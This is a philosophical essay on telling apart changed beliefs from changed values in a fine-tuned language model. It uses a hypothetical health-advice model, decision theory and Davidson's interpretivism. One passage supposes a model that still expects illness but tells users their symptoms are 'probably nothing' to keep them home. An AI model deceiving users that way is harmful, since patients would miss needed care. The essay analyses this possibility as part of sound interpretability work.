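# Changed Beliefs or Changed Values: Explaining What Fine-Tuning Did to a Language Model

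## Beliefs, desires and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to adapt an assistant to a field such as medicine, or to remove habits they dislike. It changes what the model does, and the people who run the model then want to know why. When a person starts to act differently, we usually say that either her beliefs or her desires have changed. Either explanation could also apply to a fine-tuned model, and it is hard to tell which is right.

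In a hypothetical example, a model that gives health advice tells users to see a doctor about symptoms that are usually harmless but occasionally the first sign of a serious illness. After the company fine-tunes it, the model tells users with the same symptoms to wait. Users would get this same advice whether the model now estimates that serious illness is rarer among them, gives less weight to missing an illness relative to the nuisance of a needless visit, or both.

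### A belief and a desire together

A belief is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly, while a desire favours some outcomes over others. Philosophers call both propositional attitudes because each is a stance towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of believing that it is hot outside and desiring that it be hot outside. The proposition is the same, but the two states lead to very different conduct.

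Beliefs and desires both come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today treats rain as a one-in-four chance. Utility is the corresponding number for desire, and it measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome. But desire, as Chalmers notes, has no obvious absolute scale, so utility may come down to preference for one outcome over another. It therefore means little to ask how heavily the health model weighs a missed illness on its own, but one can ask how many times more heavily it weighs a missed illness than a needless visit.

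A value is a stable desire that an agent holds for its own sake. The old health model favoured visits to the doctor, but this preference need not have been one of its values. The model may have valued users' health and favoured visits only because it believed that doctors can catch illness.

The ordinary explanation of an action needs both a belief and a desire. Donald Davidson called this pair a "primary reason" in a 1963 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the example of a light switch, which I flip because I want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. Neither attitude is enough by itself. Someone who wants light but thinks the bulb is dead won't flip the switch, and neither will someone who knows that the switch works but prefers the dark.

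When we explain what someone did in everyday talk, we seldom mention both the belief and the desire behind it. "She went to the doctor because she thought it might be serious" leaves out that she would rather not be seriously ill. We can usually guess the missing half when we are talking about people, but leaving it out is risky with a fine-tuned model. If we say "It tells people to wait because it thinks they are probably fine," we assume that the model cares about missed illness as much as it did before, but fine-tuning may have changed how much it cares.

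Davidson also held that reasons are causes. An agent can have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, and on his account the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action. This makes the question about the health model harder but more definite, because finding a belief that would make the advice sensible is not enough to explain it. Fine-tuning might have lowered the model's estimate of the chance of illness a little and weakened its concern about missed illness a lot, so that the weaker concern alone was enough to change the advice. The lower estimate would then be the wrong explanation, even though the model did have it.

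### What fine-tuning alters

A language model is a neural network, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as layers of interconnected nodes with a numerical weight on every connection. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the tokens into numbers, passes them through its layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write a reply, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

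Training adjusts a network's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network makes predictions about an enormous body of existing text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far off the predictions were. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In fine-tuning, the second stage, developers train the model on chosen pairs of prompts and responses, and commonly then on people's rankings of its answers. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, humans or other AI systems rate the quality of responses, and the model is trained to be more disposed to produce good ones.

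The procedure optimizes only the model's disposition to respond. Suppose that the health company collects a few thousand conversations in which users describe the symptoms in question, and writes for each one the answer it wants, which is to wait a few days. For each conversation, the algorithm computes the probability the model gave that answer and adjusts the weights to raise it. The loss depends on the wanted text and its probability under the model, and has no term for how common the illness is or how bad it would be to miss a case. A change in the weights can make "wait" more probable by lowering whatever serves as the model's estimate of how likely illness is, or by reducing the importance of a missed illness. Either change, or a combination of the two, reduces the loss.

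Training on ratings also doesn't show whether the model's beliefs or its desires changed, because the rater scores the answer and not what led to it. The company's intentions don't settle the question either. The company may have started the project because doctors complained that the model overestimated a rare illness, or because local clinics were full and it wanted fewer referrals. It could have written the same few thousand conversations in either case. Even if the written answers included the sentence "this is rarely serious", the training would directly reward only producing that sentence, which a model can learn to do without expecting less illness.

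A record of which weights fine-tuning changed would not by itself show whether it had changed the model's beliefs or its desires. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from lasting ones, such as a person's belief, even while asleep, that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would lie in the activations and lasting ones in the weights, which would hold both beliefs and desires with nothing to mark which is which.

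A language model may have beliefs and desires even though its training loss refers to neither. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring "all it does is predict tokens" from "the network learned by predicting tokens". A learning objective shapes a system but doesn't fully describe what the system ends up doing.

### What "belief" means when the subject is a model

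Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. At one end of the range of positions that Millière and Buckner survey is the view that attributing beliefs to a model is a category error caused by anthropomorphism. At the other end, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that anyone who says, literally and correctly, that a model answered a question is committed to its having the beliefs and intentions that answering requires.

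We can ask whether fine-tuning changed a model's beliefs or its desires without settling whether it really has either. "Belief" and "desire" here mean whatever plays those roles in the model's behaviour, and using the words does not assume that the model is conscious. Chalmers has coined a term for this usage. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he treats the systems people chat with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an interpreter can suitably read its behaviour as that of something that believes it. This definition comes from interpretivism, a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define the term and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief.

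The distinction between the roles of belief and desire applies even to systems that nobody credits with a mind. In Chalmers's example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees. If the heating fails to come on during a cold night, the sensor may be reading too high, or someone may have turned the dial down. The cold radiator doesn't show which happened, but one can check because the thermostat was designed with a separate sensor and dial. Language models were not designed with separate parts for their estimates and their aims.

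Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that one could credit even ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed simple scripts, with a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks a modern model differs in kind from ELIZA, and that philosophy must eventually decide which systems have real beliefs and desires. The health company can fix its model without waiting for that decision. But if even ELIZA can qualify for a quasi-desire, crediting a model with a quasi-belief may explain nothing, so the company should do so only if it helps predict what the model will do next.

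There is now fairly good evidence that beliefs help explain what capable models do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave a range of models the records of 500 patients from an American health survey, with 16 prompts about each patient. Three prompts asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease. The other 13 asked for a decision that depended on that likelihood, such as whether to test the patient. The study assumed that all 16 answers reflected a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's credence that the patient had the disease. It inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. It did the same with a party game of hidden roles and with forecasts of social science experiments.

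Across the three tasks, the inferred credence correctly ordered a highly capable model's remaining answers roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results for weaker models were much worse. A single number that applies across different kinds of question is roughly what one would want from a belief, although Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still decline to call it a belief.

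The evidence for desires is weaker than the evidence for beliefs. In 12 of the 13 decision prompts, the instructions supplied the stakes, as a threshold to act on, a bet with stated payoffs or a penalty for each kind of error. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a model expects than of what it favours when it hasn't been told what to favour. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough to be best explained by goals. The health model's new advice might just be a habit of wording attached to a few symptoms, in which case neither a belief nor a desire would explain it.

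### Why it matters which one changed

Chalmers distinguishes an AI system that believes a war has broken out from one that has a war as its goal. He also gives the example of a system that believes lenders often deny loans to members of some demographic group, and one that has such denials as its goal. Both systems represent the same proposition, but the first could be an accurate observer, while the second is a danger to the people it deals with.

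The health model is a milder case, since no one supposes that it wants people to be ill, but the two explanations still predict different answers to new questions. A nurse planning a clinic might ask it how many of a thousand patients with these symptoms will turn out to be seriously ill. If the fine-tuning changed the model's belief, its estimate should be lower than before. If the fine-tuning changed only how much weight the model gives to missing an illness, the estimate should stay the same, provided that the model reports what it expects. A user might also ask whether a faint smell of gas in the kitchen can wait until Monday. A mistaken belief about one illness would not affect the answer, but a weaker concern about missed dangers might well do so, depending on how widely the change spread.

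The difference also determines whether the model is mistaken or dishonest. Smolin and Wilder point out that deception means *knowingly* misleading someone. A model that expects little illness and writes "this is probably nothing" is mistaken, but one that still expects as much illness as before and writes this to keep the user at home may be deceiving the user.

The right repair also depends on whether the model's beliefs or its preferences changed. If the belief is wrong, the company should give the model accurate figures, either in its prompt or through training. If the model had the right figures all along but has stopped caring about missed illnesses, those figures won't help, and the company needs to retrain its preferences. Retraining the preferences when the belief is wrong is a harder mistake to notice. Suppose the model underestimates the risk of the illness, and the company trains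 it to be more averse to missing one. The model gives its old advice again and passes the company's test on the original symptoms. But it still gives the nurse too low a figure, and it may now send users with trivial complaints to the doctor, even though it had judged their risks correctly.

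## Why one change in behaviour fits two explanations

The health company can watch its model's advice change without learning whether the model now expects less illness or cares less about missing it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. What the model advises depends jointly on its credence that the user is seriously ill and on its error weight, which is how many times worse a missed illness counts than a needless visit.
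2. Many different pairs of credence and error weight produce the same advice.
3. Fine-tuning may alter the credence, the error weight or both.

So we can't tell from the change in advice alone whether the model's beliefs or its values changed. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. Other evidence might still settle the question.

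### How credence and error weight combine

Premise 1 comes from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. For each option, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose the health model can either advise a visit or advise waiting. Sending a healthy user to the doctor costs 1 unit, and telling a seriously ill user to wait costs w units, where w is the error weight. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If the model's credence in serious illness is p, waiting has an expected cost of p × w and a visit has an expected cost of 1 − p. The model therefore advises a visit when p × w is larger than 1 − p, which is the same as

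p/(1 − p) × w > 1.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of illness, so the advice depends only on the odds multiplied by the error weight.

Before fine-tuning, the model has a credence of 0.10, which gives odds of 1/9, and an error weight of 19. The odds times the weight equal 19/9 (about 2.11), and the model advises a visit. After fine-tuning, the product is 4/9 (about 0.44), and the model advises waiting. This drop could come from a change in belief alone, with the credence falling to 4/175 (about 0.023) and the weight staying at 19, or from a change in value alone, with the weight falling to 4 and the credence staying at 0.10.

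The model advises a visit when its credence is above a decision threshold of 1/(1 + w), where w is the error weight. With an error weight of 19, the threshold is 0.05. On the belief explanation, the credence fell below this threshold. On the value explanation, the credence stayed the same and the threshold rose above it, to 0.20.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different advice each time. A simple way to account for this is to set the chance of advising a visit equal to the product divided by one plus the product. Under both explanations, the chance is then 68% before fine-tuning and 31% afterwards.

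Premise 1 would be false if the new advice were only a habit of wording. Smolin and Wilder's results make the premise reasonable for capable models. If it is false, the company is no better off, because it has another explanation to consider.

### More cases, same advice

A wider range of cases may not separate the two explanations. Suppose the model advises four groups of users whose symptoms differ in how worrying they are.

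| Credence before | Chance of advising a visit, before | Credence after, if only the belief changed (weight 19) | Chance of advising a visit, after: belief changed | Chance of advising a visit, after: weight changed to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% | 0.004 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 68% | 0.023 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 89% | 0.083 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 95% | 0.174 | 80% | 80% |

The value explanation divides the error weight by 4.75, from 19 to 4. The belief explanation divides the odds of illness by 4.75 in every group. Both divide the product by 4.75, so they would agree in any further row.

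A combination of both changes could also explain the new advice. If fine-tuning halved the odds of illness on the original symptoms, bringing the credence to 1/19 (about 0.053), and cut the error weight to 8, the product would again be 4/9. Either quantity could even have risen. The model would give the same advice if its credence had risen to 0.20 and its error weight had fallen to about 1.8, or if its error weight had doubled to 38 and its credence had fallen to about 0.012. So the company can't tell from the advice alone whether the model now gives missed illness less weight than before, the same weight or more.

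Telling the model more about a user doesn't help separate the two explanations either, if the new detail only revises the model's existing estimate. Suppose the user mentions a further symptom that is ten times as common among the seriously ill as among others. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds of illness by ten. The model's credence that the user is seriously ill rises from 0.023 to 0.19 on the belief explanation and from 0.10 to 0.53 on the value explanation, but both explanations predict that it advises a visit 82% of the time. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, noted more generally that rival pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit the same choices will still fit the same choices after both sets of probabilities are updated on the same evidence. A prompt that stated the chance of illness outright would work differently, because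 it would replace the model's estimate instead of revising it.

### The general form of the problem

In the example, the user is either seriously ill or not. Decision theorists call these possibilities states, and the trade-off between credence and error weight holds for any number of them.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability pᵢ to each state i, and let uᵢ(x) be the utility of outcome x in that state. The subscript on u allows utility to be state-dependent, so the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of pᵢ times the utility of the act's outcome in state i.

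We can choose any positive number cᵢ for each state, multiply each probability by its cᵢ, and divide the results by their total so that they still add up to 1. We then divide the utilities in each state by the same cᵢ. The two factors cancel within each state, so the change only divides every act's expected utility by the same total. An agent with the new probabilities and utilities therefore ranks all acts as before and makes the same choices.

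This procedure turns the value explanation of the health model into the belief explanation. The value explanation has a 0.10 probability of illness and a cost of 4 for missing it. Multiplying the probability of illness by 4/19 and leaving the probability of health at 0.90 gives two numbers that add up to 0.921. Dividing the first number by that total gives the belief explanation's probability of illness, 0.023. Dividing the cost of a missed illness by 4/19 gives the belief explanation's cost, 19.

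Choices identify probability and utility only as a pair (Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). Any probabilities that give every state a nonzero chance will fit the same choices if the utilities are adjusted to match.

The problem is familiar outside AI. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of someone who buys health insurance. She may think an injury is likely, or she may think it unlikely but dread it. Her purchases fit any probability of injury strictly between 0 and 1. Governments face the same problem when people won't wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should have them redesigned, but if they believe only reckless drivers crash, an information campaign would be more suitable.

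### Savage's assumption

Economists nevertheless often infer people's probabilities from their choices. They usually rely on the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If fifty dollars must be worth as much to me when it rains as when it is dry, we can't divide the utility of money by one factor for rain and another for dry weather. We have to use the same factor for both, and it cancels out when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, leaving only one set of probabilities.

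An agent's choices can't show whether the assumption is true of her. Savage's axioms include conditions on choice meant to keep the state from influencing utility. Under one of them, the size of the prize should not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. But Baccelli's argument shows that someone with state-dependent utilities can satisfy all the axioms, and the theory will then assign her probabilities that aren't hers.

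Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates this with a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife asks a decision theorist to infer his expert opinion from the bets he is willing to take. Suppose he thinks the two results are equally likely, but if she died he would enjoy everything half as much, including his winnings. He will then prefer a bet on her survival to the same bet on her death. A theorist who assumes that money matters equally to him either way will conclude that he puts her chances at two in three. If grief would make money worthless to him, he will see no point in betting on her death, and the theorist will conclude that he is certain she will live. In both versions Mr Smith's choices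 obey all of Savage's axioms, so the theorist cannot detect the mistake from those choices.

Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from a person's choices. If widowhood would make Mr Smith more cautious about money, so that large sums lost more of their appeal than small ones, he could prefer to bet on one event when the prize was 100 dollars and on another when it was 9. This would break the axiom about the size of prizes, and the theorist would notice. The change in the health model's error weight can't be detected this way, because it scales everything at stake in one state by a single factor.

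### Why betting doesn't restore the answer

The company might try the same method and offer its model points for correctly predicting whether a user is seriously ill. If the points matter half as much to the model when the user turns out to be ill, a model with a credence of 0.10 that the user is ill will bet as if its credence were 0.053. The bet measures credence multiplied by how much the points matter in that state, and this is the same kind of product the company was trying to separate into its factors.

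Savage replied to Aumann that such cases describe the outcomes in too little detail. Mr Smith wins either fifty dollars with his wife alive or fifty dollars with his wife dead, and these are different outcomes that may have different utilities even if utility doesn't depend on the state. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, so Mr Smith would have to rank acts that give him fifty dollars and a living wife in the state in which she has died. Baccelli also objects that redescribing the outcomes this way rules out state-dependent utility by definition, when the question was whether a given agent has it.

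The health model's outcomes already have the form Savage recommended. A missed illness can happen only when the user is ill, and a needless visit only when the user is well. No outcome occurs in both states, so the assumption that an outcome is worth the same in both doesn't apply to any of them. Offering points adds an outcome that can occur in either state, but that requires defending the claim that points are worth the same in both.

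It is usually reasonable to assume that money matters equally to a person whichever horse wins a race. We know from our own lives that most of us would spend fifty dollars in much the same way whatever the result. A language model has no use for money, and whatever makes it respond to points came from its training. Nothing in the training described so far would make points matter equally to it whether or not the user is ill.

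Assuming that utilities are equal across states also prejudges the result when comparing two versions of a model. If the value explanation is right, fine-tuning made the model care less about what happens in one particular state. An analyst who assumes equal utilities can't record that change and will count all of it as a change in belief. Karni and Schmeidler pick out a unique set of probabilities by convention, scaling the utilities so that a small gain is worth the same in every state. This lets them state standard results about investment for people whose utilities depend on the state, but they add that the probabilities needn't represent what the person believes.

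Some decision theorists no longer try to separate credence from value and work only with their product. The product would be enough if the company only wanted to forecast how many users its model will send to the doctor. But the nurse who asked how many of a thousand patients are seriously ill needs the credence by itself.

The problem has exceptions when the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case". In the simplest example, a person has no idea how likely an injury is and judges every insurance contract by the worse of its two outcomes. She will buy cover until she would be equally well off injured or healthy, so we can infer from her purchase how her utilities in the two states compare. Mononen proves a similar result for a large family of decision rules, provided the agent is unsure of the relative likelihood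 of every pair of states that matter to her.

Baccelli's 2019 paper also finds that beliefs become easier to identify outside expected utility. It assumes that the utility of an outcome in a state doesn't vary with the act that produced it, and Baccelli warns that the probabilities recovered this way may mix what a person believes with how much she dislikes uncertainty. To use either result, the company would need much more evidence than its model's occasional advice to wait or see a doctor. It would have to observe the model choosing among many finely graded options and find that those choices follow a suitable rule.

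### Rationality as a third unknown

So far the model has turned its credence and error weight into advice by a known rule, but in practice nobody is sure of the rule, and it can matter. Research on inferring preferences from behaviour often assumes that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of that option's expected utility. Under one version of that rule, in which a needless visit counts as a loss of exactly one unit, the two explanations predict nearly the same advice for the original symptoms. The model would advise a visit 37% of the time if its belief had changed and 38% of the time if its value had. For users with an initial credence of 0.50, the figures would be 92% and 82%. A company could use that gap to tell the explanations apart if it knew the rule, but if it were guessing, it might only be measuring the error in its guess.

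Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what happens when the rule is completely unknown. They imagine an AI system that observes a person and tries to infer what she wants. Her policy states what she does in every situation. Her reward function represents what she wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of her rationality and biases, and also her false beliefs, since these too can keep people from getting what they want. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces her actual policy.

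Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So a person's behaviour alone can't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants. An assistant that acts on a guess about her wishes can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

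One would like to dismiss such planners as silly, and the obvious ground for doing so is that simpler explanations are better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favours the silly ones. They describe three degenerate pairs, each of which fits any policy at all:

- an indifferent planner, which follows the policy no matter what, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
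- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward function.

For the health model, the first pair describes a system that wants nothing and just produces its advice. The second describes a system that wants only to give exactly that advice. The third describes a system that wants to give any advice but that and fails every time.

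Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a program needs only a few extra instructions to output any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for a sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

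They also show that every pair of planner and reward function has an opposite. If you reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives, the two changes cancel. Suppose a health model has a reward function that favours catching illness and a planner that is fairly good at it. Its opposite has a reward function that favours users' illnesses going unnoticed and a planner so bad at this that it keeps sending them to the doctor. The two models give identical advice in every conversation, and their descriptions are about equally long.

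The last step of the argument is weaker because it relies on a conjecture. To show that simplicity would select a degenerate pair over a reasonable one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be much more complex, which they conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable account of a person must include a lot of detail about her mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple recipe.

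A reasonable account of a person may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, because human behaviour is very complex. If people act through beliefs and desires, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might contain those beliefs and desires. The degenerate pairs, which add instructions to the policy, would then be slightly longer.

The argument may also prove too much. One could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that one can predict all of a person's behaviour without deciding which parts of it are mistakes, so the shortest program can leave that information out. The conjecture remains open, but the opposite pair doesn't depend on it. A program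 that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to think that the health model aims to help its users.

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. The philosophical principle of charity, that we should interpret people as largely right and reasonable, is one such assumption.

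### More conversations are not enough

More conversations about the original symptoms would not show whether the model's beliefs or its values changed. If the company has seen only a hundred, its estimate of 31% could easily be off by nine percentage points. Ten thousand would cut the error to about one point. But the belief explanation and the value explanation both predict exactly 31%, so a more precise estimate would not favour either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows the whole policy and has nothing more to learn by watching.

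They distinguish their problem from two milder ones. The first is that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the best action. This is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The second is that an observer may have seen an agent in too few environments. If the agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough environments solves the problem. If the agent may be irrational, more environments needn't help, because the observer can attribute whatever it does in each one to its planner.

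More data can still eliminate some explanations. Suppose fine-tuning had left the model's credence and error weight unchanged, but the model had begun to do the opposite of what they imply it should. It would advise a visit for the original symptoms 32% of the time, and a hundred conversations would not be enough to distinguish that from 31%. But for users with an even chance of serious illness, it would advise a visit only 5% of the time, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned model. A few dozen conversations with such users would be enough to refute this explanation. No number of conversations of this sort would refute the belief explanation without also refuting the value explanation.

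### Whether the older version helps

Unlike someone observing a stranger, the company has the model as it was before fine-tuning. Comparing the two versions shows that the product fell by a factor of 4.75, and whether it fell by that factor for all symptoms or only some. Quirks that both versions share may also cancel out when the two are compared, though fine-tuning may have changed the planner too.

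Premise 3 still holds after the comparison, because either change would have made the wanted answers more probable. But the premise is only about what is possible, and one kind of change may well be more common than the other. If the company knew that this sort of training nearly always changes beliefs, it could reasonably favour the belief explanation, but that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the change in the advice.

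Reasonable ways of comparing a change in credence with a change in error weight give different answers about which is smaller. The company therefore couldn't choose between the two explanations just by preferring the one that requires the smaller change, even if it knew that the old model had a credence of 0.10 and an error weight of 19. That preference does have some appeal, since fine-tuning starts from the old model and adjusts it step by step.

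One could measure both changes on a scale from 0 to 1 by using the decision threshold in place of the error weight. For the original symptoms, the belief explanation requires the smaller change, because the credence falls by 0.077 while the threshold would have to rise by 0.15. For users with an initial credence of 0.50, the value explanation requires the smaller change, because the threshold still rises by only 0.15 while the credence would have to fall by 0.326. So even for the same model, which explanation requires the smaller change depends on the users one considers.

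Measuring by ratios removes this inconsistency and produces a tie, because one explanation divides the odds by 4.75 and the other divides the error weight by 4.75. If we plot the logarithms of the odds and the error weight on two axes, the shortest line to the new advice changes both equally, giving a credence of about 0.049 and an error weight of about 8.7. The rule would now select a mixture that neither side had proposed. If we instead add the distances along each axis, every mixture in which neither quantity rises ties with the two pure explanations.

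Counting the separate changes is no more reliable. The value explanation needs one new error weight, while the belief explanation seems to need a new credence for every group of users, which favours the value explanation. But a single new belief, such as that people who write to health services exaggerate their symptoms, could lower all of those credences together. Each explanation would then need only one change.

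The company could also calculate how far fine-tuning moved the network's weights. But that would measure only the change that took place, and the rule compares that change with ones that didn't. To apply the rule, the company would have to find the nearest network in which only the belief had changed and the nearest in which only the value had. To recognise either one, it would already need a way to tell a changed belief from a changed value.

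## How Davidson, Lewis and Dennett choose between interpretations

People face the company's problem whenever they try to understand one another, and they usually solve it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each tried to explain how this is possible. All three accept some form of interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be something we can explain and predict well by attributing them. If they are right, the rules for interpreting the health model define what it is for the model to have a belief, as well as helping us find out what it believes.

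### Davidson's three unknowns

Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of what the speaker thinks. He called this task radical interpretation, adapting a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. Quine in which a linguist hears a stranger say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The stranger accepts the sentence because of both what it means and what he believes. It might mean that there is a rabbit, in which case he has seen correctly, or that there is a hare, in which case he has mistaken the rabbit for one.

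The linguist can make progress by assuming what the stranger believes and then working out what his words mean. Following the principle of charity, she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place, which is that a rabbit has just run past. If he accepts "Gavagai!" when and only when rabbits appear, she can conclude that it means there is a rabbit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson's philosophy of language divides the principle into two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically, and also that he is right about the plain facts in front of them both. The principle allows for more error in beliefs about things that neither of them can directly observe.

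In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that we understand people when we can explain what they do, including what they say, by their beliefs and desires. An interpreter must therefore work out desire along with meaning and belief. Davidson extends charity to desire, so the interpreter has to find many shared values, as well as many shared beliefs, before she can make sense of a particular disagreement.

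For the health model, the third unknown offers another possible explanation. Suppose the nurse asks how many of a thousand patients with these symptoms are seriously ill, and the model used to answer 100 but now answers 23. It may expect less illness than before, or it may now use "seriously ill" more narrowly, perhaps only for patients who need a hospital within days. A few thousand conversations are unlikely to have changed much of the English that the model learned from an enormous body of text, but the company would still be wise to ask the nurse's question in several wordings.

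### Ramsey's method

Davidson built on a method that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in the 1920s for working out a person's credences and utilities from her preferences. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Find a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Offer her a gamble that pays a good prize for heads and a poor one for tails, and another with the prizes swapped. If she doesn't mind which she gets, her credence in heads is 0.5.
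2. Use the coin to measure utilities. If she is indifferent between a third prize for certain and a coin toss between the good prize and the poor one, the third prize is halfway between them in utility. More tosses fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Use the scale to measure other credences. Give the good prize a utility of 1 and the poor one 0. If she is indifferent between a certain prize worth 0.3 and a gamble that pays the good prize if it rains and the poor one if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.3.

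Davidson illustrates the last step with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. The easier of two mountains may or may not give her the view, and the harder one certainly will. Suppose she values climbing the harder mountain halfway between climbing the easier one and getting the view, and climbing it and not getting the view. She will then choose the easier mountain if she thinks it is more likely than not to give her the view. So if we know what she values, we can infer from her choice something about what she believes. Davidson concludes that desire is in one sense more basic than belief, since we can work out someone's beliefs if we know enough about her desires, but not the other way round.

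Ramsey's method assumes that a prize is worth the same however the gamble turns out, which may be false of the health model if its utilities are state-dependent. Davidson worried instead that an interpreter who is still learning a stranger's language can't tell that the stranger is considering a gamble, because he would first have to understand the stranger's way of saying "you win if it rains".

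### Preferences between sentences

Davidson therefore turned to Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people prefer some propositions to be true rather than others. He replaced the propositions with sentences, so his data are facts of the form "she would rather this sentence were true than that one". He thought an interpreter could know these facts before knowing what either sentence means.

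These preferences carry information about belief because good news is worth less the more we expected it. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is no news at all, so we can set its desirability at 0. If someone's credence in a sentence S is p, the desirabilities of S and its negation must then balance:

p × des(S) + (1 − p) × des(not S) = 0.

In Davidson's example, someone might be as pleased to learn that she will find a quarter in the street tomorrow as to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow. Suppose both outcomes have a desirability of 1. Not finding a quarter would hardly bother her, so its desirability might be −0.01, and the equation gives her a credence of about 0.01 in finding one. If nuclear war has a desirability of −10,000, her credence that there will be no war is about 0.9999.

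Davidson's full procedure, which he calls only an outline, runs as follows:

1. Record which sentences the speaker would rather were true.
2. Find the expression in her language that means "not both", from the pattern it makes in her preferences. "Not", "and" and "or" can all be defined from it.
3. Use Jeffrey's method to give each sentence a credence and a desirability.
4. Use the inferences she regularly makes to identify words such as "all" and "some", and then to sort her other words into names, predicates and so on.
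5. See what raises her credence in each sentence. If rain nearby raises it, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Her credence in it should also rise when she accepts a sentence that seems to mean there is a patter on the roof.
6. Now that her sentences have meanings, read off what she believes and desires.

The interpreter relies on charity mostly in step 5, when assuming that rain makes the speaker think it is raining. Davidson acknowledges that nobody learns a language this way. He wanted to show that beliefs, desires and meanings have enough structure for an interpreter to work out all three.

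Davidson had trouble with step 2, and Rabinowicz traces his attempts in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. In 1978 Davidson tried to identify the connective "neither ... nor" by assuming that anyone who prefers p to q also prefers not-q to not-p. Expected utility theory guarantees this only when p and q are probabilistically independent. In 1979 he tried "either ... or, but not both" instead, testing whether a speaker who prefers p to q ranks "exactly one of p and q" no higher than p and no lower than q. The logician Stig Kanger showed him in Oslo that this test fails too.

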